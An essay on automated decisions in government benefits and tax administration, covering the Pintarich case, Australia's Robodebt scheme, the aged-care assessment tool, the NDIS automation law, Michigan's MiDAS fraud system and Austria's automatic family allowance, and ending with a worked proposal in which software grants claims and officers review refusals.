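In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a letter from the tax office had cancelled nearly all the interest a taxpayer owed. Two of the three judges agreed that the letter naturally read that way, but still found for the tax office. They held that an official makes a decision only by reaching a conclusion and then expressing it, and nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. They accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a case would rarely arise.

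The third judge, Duncan Kerr, doubted that it would be so rare, given how much agencies now rely on automation. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. An official in that position couldn't later claim to have decided nothing. He also worried about the bank, which had relied on the letter when it lent money.

AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that three of the four judges who considered the case sided with the tax office, including the first to hear it, who had looked for a process of deliberation by the officer. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal. The Tax Institute (2018) published a practitioner's complaint that the debate over what counts as a decision was no practical help in running a modern tax system.

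Kerr had the better argument, because people have to be able to rely on official letters. Australia's benefits statute would help the kitchen worker if an authorised program had cancelled her debt. It might not help if an officer had used a template and sent the wrong paragraph, since the program would only have written the letter. A benefits agency should therefore list which of its automated letters are decisions, and stand by any that a recipient would reasonably take to be one.

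### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for finding and collecting overpaid benefits. It began as a pilot in 2015 and ran until November 2019. The benefits agency, Centrelink, took each person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, Centrelink asked for an explanation. When people didn't reply, or no longer had their payslips, it often treated the average as their real income and demanded money back.

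Suppose the kitchen worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year. She then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the averaging makes it look as if Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights. Centrelink then demands A$5,850 from her, although she owes nothing.

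The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. An annual average matches fortnightly earnings only when those earnings are steady, and people on benefits often have irregular earnings. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, found that the income averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act. Centrelink also left people to disprove the debts, whereas its staff had previously often asked employers for payslips.

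Robodebt did not use AI. Its false debts came from an unlawful method, not from computer errors, and a clerk with a calculator would have produced the same debts more slowly. The officials and ministers who adopted the method and kept using it were at fault. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law.

In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000. The government repaid that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

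Holding individuals to account took much longer. The royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials in 2023 and referred some people to other authorities. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the code of conduct 97 times between them. Most had already left the public service, which limited the penalties. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate the people referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025. Taxpayers have paid nearly all the compensation.

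Germany's section 35a might not have prevented this, because dividing by 26 leaves an official no discretion. Requiring an officer to approve each debt would not have prevented it either, if the officer had instructions to use the average. The people Centrelink pursued needed someone to refuse to approve the method.

### What Australia has changed since

The royal commission called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. The department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government was still only setting out to develop the framework, which iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* lists among the government's AI safety priorities.

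Australia has extended automation to funding decisions about older people's care. Since November 2025, human assessors have collected information about each person, and a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has used it to work out how much support to fund. iTnews reports that the assessors could not override the tool. Many people whose health had worsened asked for a new assessment and were given less support. A Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill that would require the tool to support the assessors' professional judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed it at the time of the iTnews report.

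Here people prepared the case and the software decided it, which reverses the usual arrangement where a person signs off on the software's work. Anyone who checked only for human involvement would have found plenty of it, but only in the preparation.

On 19 August 2026, Parliament passed a separate law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support (NDIS, 2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes computers handling "some administrative tasks", such as claims and payments. This description makes the power sound narrower than it was in the bill as introduced. According to iTnews, the bill allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and forming a state of mind. The Human Technology Institute (2026),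 a university research centre, told the Senate that the head of the agency that runs the scheme could automate many types of administrative decision.

That wording would let software do what section 35a forbids in Germany. An amendment requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. People could read about a new system in that time, but they would have very little time to challenge it.

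Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill in September that would take the opposite approach. It would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements and require a human override for high-risk uses, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also create a public register of systems. Australia needs one, because only four of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions disclosed that they do so, according to IDM.

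### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which looked for differences between claimants' reports and employers' records. One of its methods resembled Robodebt's. It could spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks and so attribute earnings to weeks when the worker had none.

MiDAS then decided whether the claimant had lied, which Robodebt did not do. It sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If a claimant did not answer in time, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without a staff member considering the case. Michigan's penalty was four times the overpayment, so someone accused of taking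 $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest. The agency collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Staff involvement gave claimants little protection, since nearly half of the people staff found guilty had not committed fraud. An earlier review of about 22,000 of the computer's findings had put the error rate at 93%, but the difference doesn't show that staff halved it, because they may have handled clearer cases.

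The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015, and the state moved the agency's director to another job in 2017. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could sue the agency for violating their constitutional rights. The state settled that case for $20 million, and the public paid for most of the harm, as in Australia.

A requirement for individual assessment like Finland's would probably have stopped MiDAS, because comparing two wage figures doesn't show whether a claimant lied or misunderstood. A benefits agency can let software flag a discrepancy and send the claimant a question about it. An officer should decide whether there was fraud, after trying to reach the claimant, and should never treat a failure to reply as an admission.

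### Automatic grants in Austria

Austria has granted family allowance for newborn children without an application since 2015. When a birth in Austria enters the civil register, the tax authority's software checks the official data on the child and parents. If everything is in order, the authority writes to the parents and starts paying. If something is missing, it asks the parents for the information instead of turning them down.

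No scandal like Robodebt or MiDAS has followed, but that is weaker evidence than a published error rate. The allowance suits automation because it depends on a birth and a family's residence, which rarely change and are well recorded in registers. Families with a child born abroad still have to apply. The kitchen worker's benefit is harder to automate because it depends on earnings that change every fortnight.

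### Sending refusals to an officer

Austria's arrangement suggests a rule under which software grants claims and an officer handles the rest. Finnish Customs follows a version of this rule when it reviews its own decisions. Software may settle a review if the customer gets what they claimed, but an official always issues a decision that is adverse or deviates from the claim.

To test the rule, suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims. Its software would grant 70,000 and refuse 30,000, and 5% of the refusals would be wrong. Under full automation, the agency wrongly refuses 1,500 people. If one in ten of them appeals and wins, 150 get their money and 1,350 remain wrongly refused.

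Now suppose officers consider the 30,000 claims before any refusal goes out. Careful officers recognise 60% of the wrong refusals, while hurried ones recognise 20%. Both also grant 1% of the 28,500 claims that the software was right to refuse.

| | Full automation | Careful officers | Hurried officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 1,500 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Win on appeal | 150 | 60 | 120 |
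| Stay refused | 1,350 | 540 | 1,080 |
| Wrongly granted by officers | 0 | 285 | 285 |

Careful officers save 810 people from a lasting wrongful refusal. At 20 minutes a claim, this takes 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six full-time officers. If an hour costs £30, the agency spends a little over 12 hours and about £370 on each person helped, which is not much if the benefit is worth £300 a month.

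The hurried officers correct 300 wrong refusals but add 285 wrong grants, so they reduce the total number of mistakes by only 15. An agency that adopts the rule without funding the time officers need therefore gains very little from it. Automation bias may also be strong here, because 95% of the refusals in the officers' queue are correct. To counter this, the agency could mix in claims that the software would grant, without telling the officers which ones they are.

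Waiting also harms people. If the officers take six weeks to work through the queue, the 1,500 people who should have been paid at once go without money in the meantime. Temporary payments would help them, but the other 28,500 people in the queue would have to repay theirs.

Some refusals are so simple that an officer adds nothing. A 15-year-old can't get a benefit that starts at 18. If 10,000 of the refusals depend on a single fact like this, the agency could automate them and save a third of the officers' hours. Before refusing anyone, it should tell them which fact it is relying on and give them a chance to correct it, in case someone has typed their birth year as 2011 instead of 2001.

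The rule suits benefits better than it suited the council's 60 hardship grants. A benefits agency pays everyone who qualifies, so an officer can approve the kitchen worker's claim without taking money from the next applicant.

### Grants that turn into debts

Some automatic grants will also be wrong, although the rule treats grants as safe. If 2% of the 70,000 automatic grants go to people who don't qualify, that is 1,400 people, nearly as many as full automation wrongly refuses. None of them is likely to appeal, and many will believe they are entitled to the money.

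If the agency notices after six months, each of these people has received £1,800 and probably spent it. Together they owe £2.5 million. For someone on a low income, repaying £1,800 may be worse than a prompt refusal, because after a refusal they might have found other help or taken on more work. A rule that automates grants can therefore leave people in debt as Robodebt did, although these people would actually owe the money.

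The agency can cut the average debt from £1,800 to £300 by comparing each new claimant's earnings with payroll records after a month. It should also have officers read a random 2% of the grants. Reading those 1,400 claims would take about 470 hours and find around 28 wrong ones, from which the agency could estimate that the true error rate is probably between 1.4% and 2.9%.

If the agency overpaid a claimant who had given it correct information, it should usually write off the overpayment. This costs taxpayers money, but it gives the agency a reason to find its errors quickly. Otherwise claimants pay when software approves claims too easily, and the agency can report short waiting times while their debts build up.

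An agency can also get around the rule with partial awards. If the kitchen worker is due £300 a month and the software grants her £120, the agency may count this as a grant even though it has refused her £180. The Finnish customs rule prevents this by sending any decision that deviates from the claim to an official. If 5,000 of the 70,000 awards are for less than people claimed, officers will need about 1,700 more hours to consider them. The same principle should cover later cuts to a benefit, which can be harder to bear than a refusal because the claimant has already signed a lease or arranged childcare.

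### Who should sign for the rules

A named senior official should sign for the rules on eligibility and amounts, attaching written legal advice that each calculation matches the statute. For Robodebt, that official would have had to sign for the division by 26 with the 2014 warning attached. They might still have signed, but it would have been much easier to establish who knew about the warning.

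Debt recovery needs a separate, independent owner with the power to stop collection for everyone the calculation affects. Before the agency asks anyone to repay a debt, an officer should have evidence of what that person earned in the period the debt covers. The agency can usually get the payslips from the employer, who is far more likely than the kitchen worker to have kept them.
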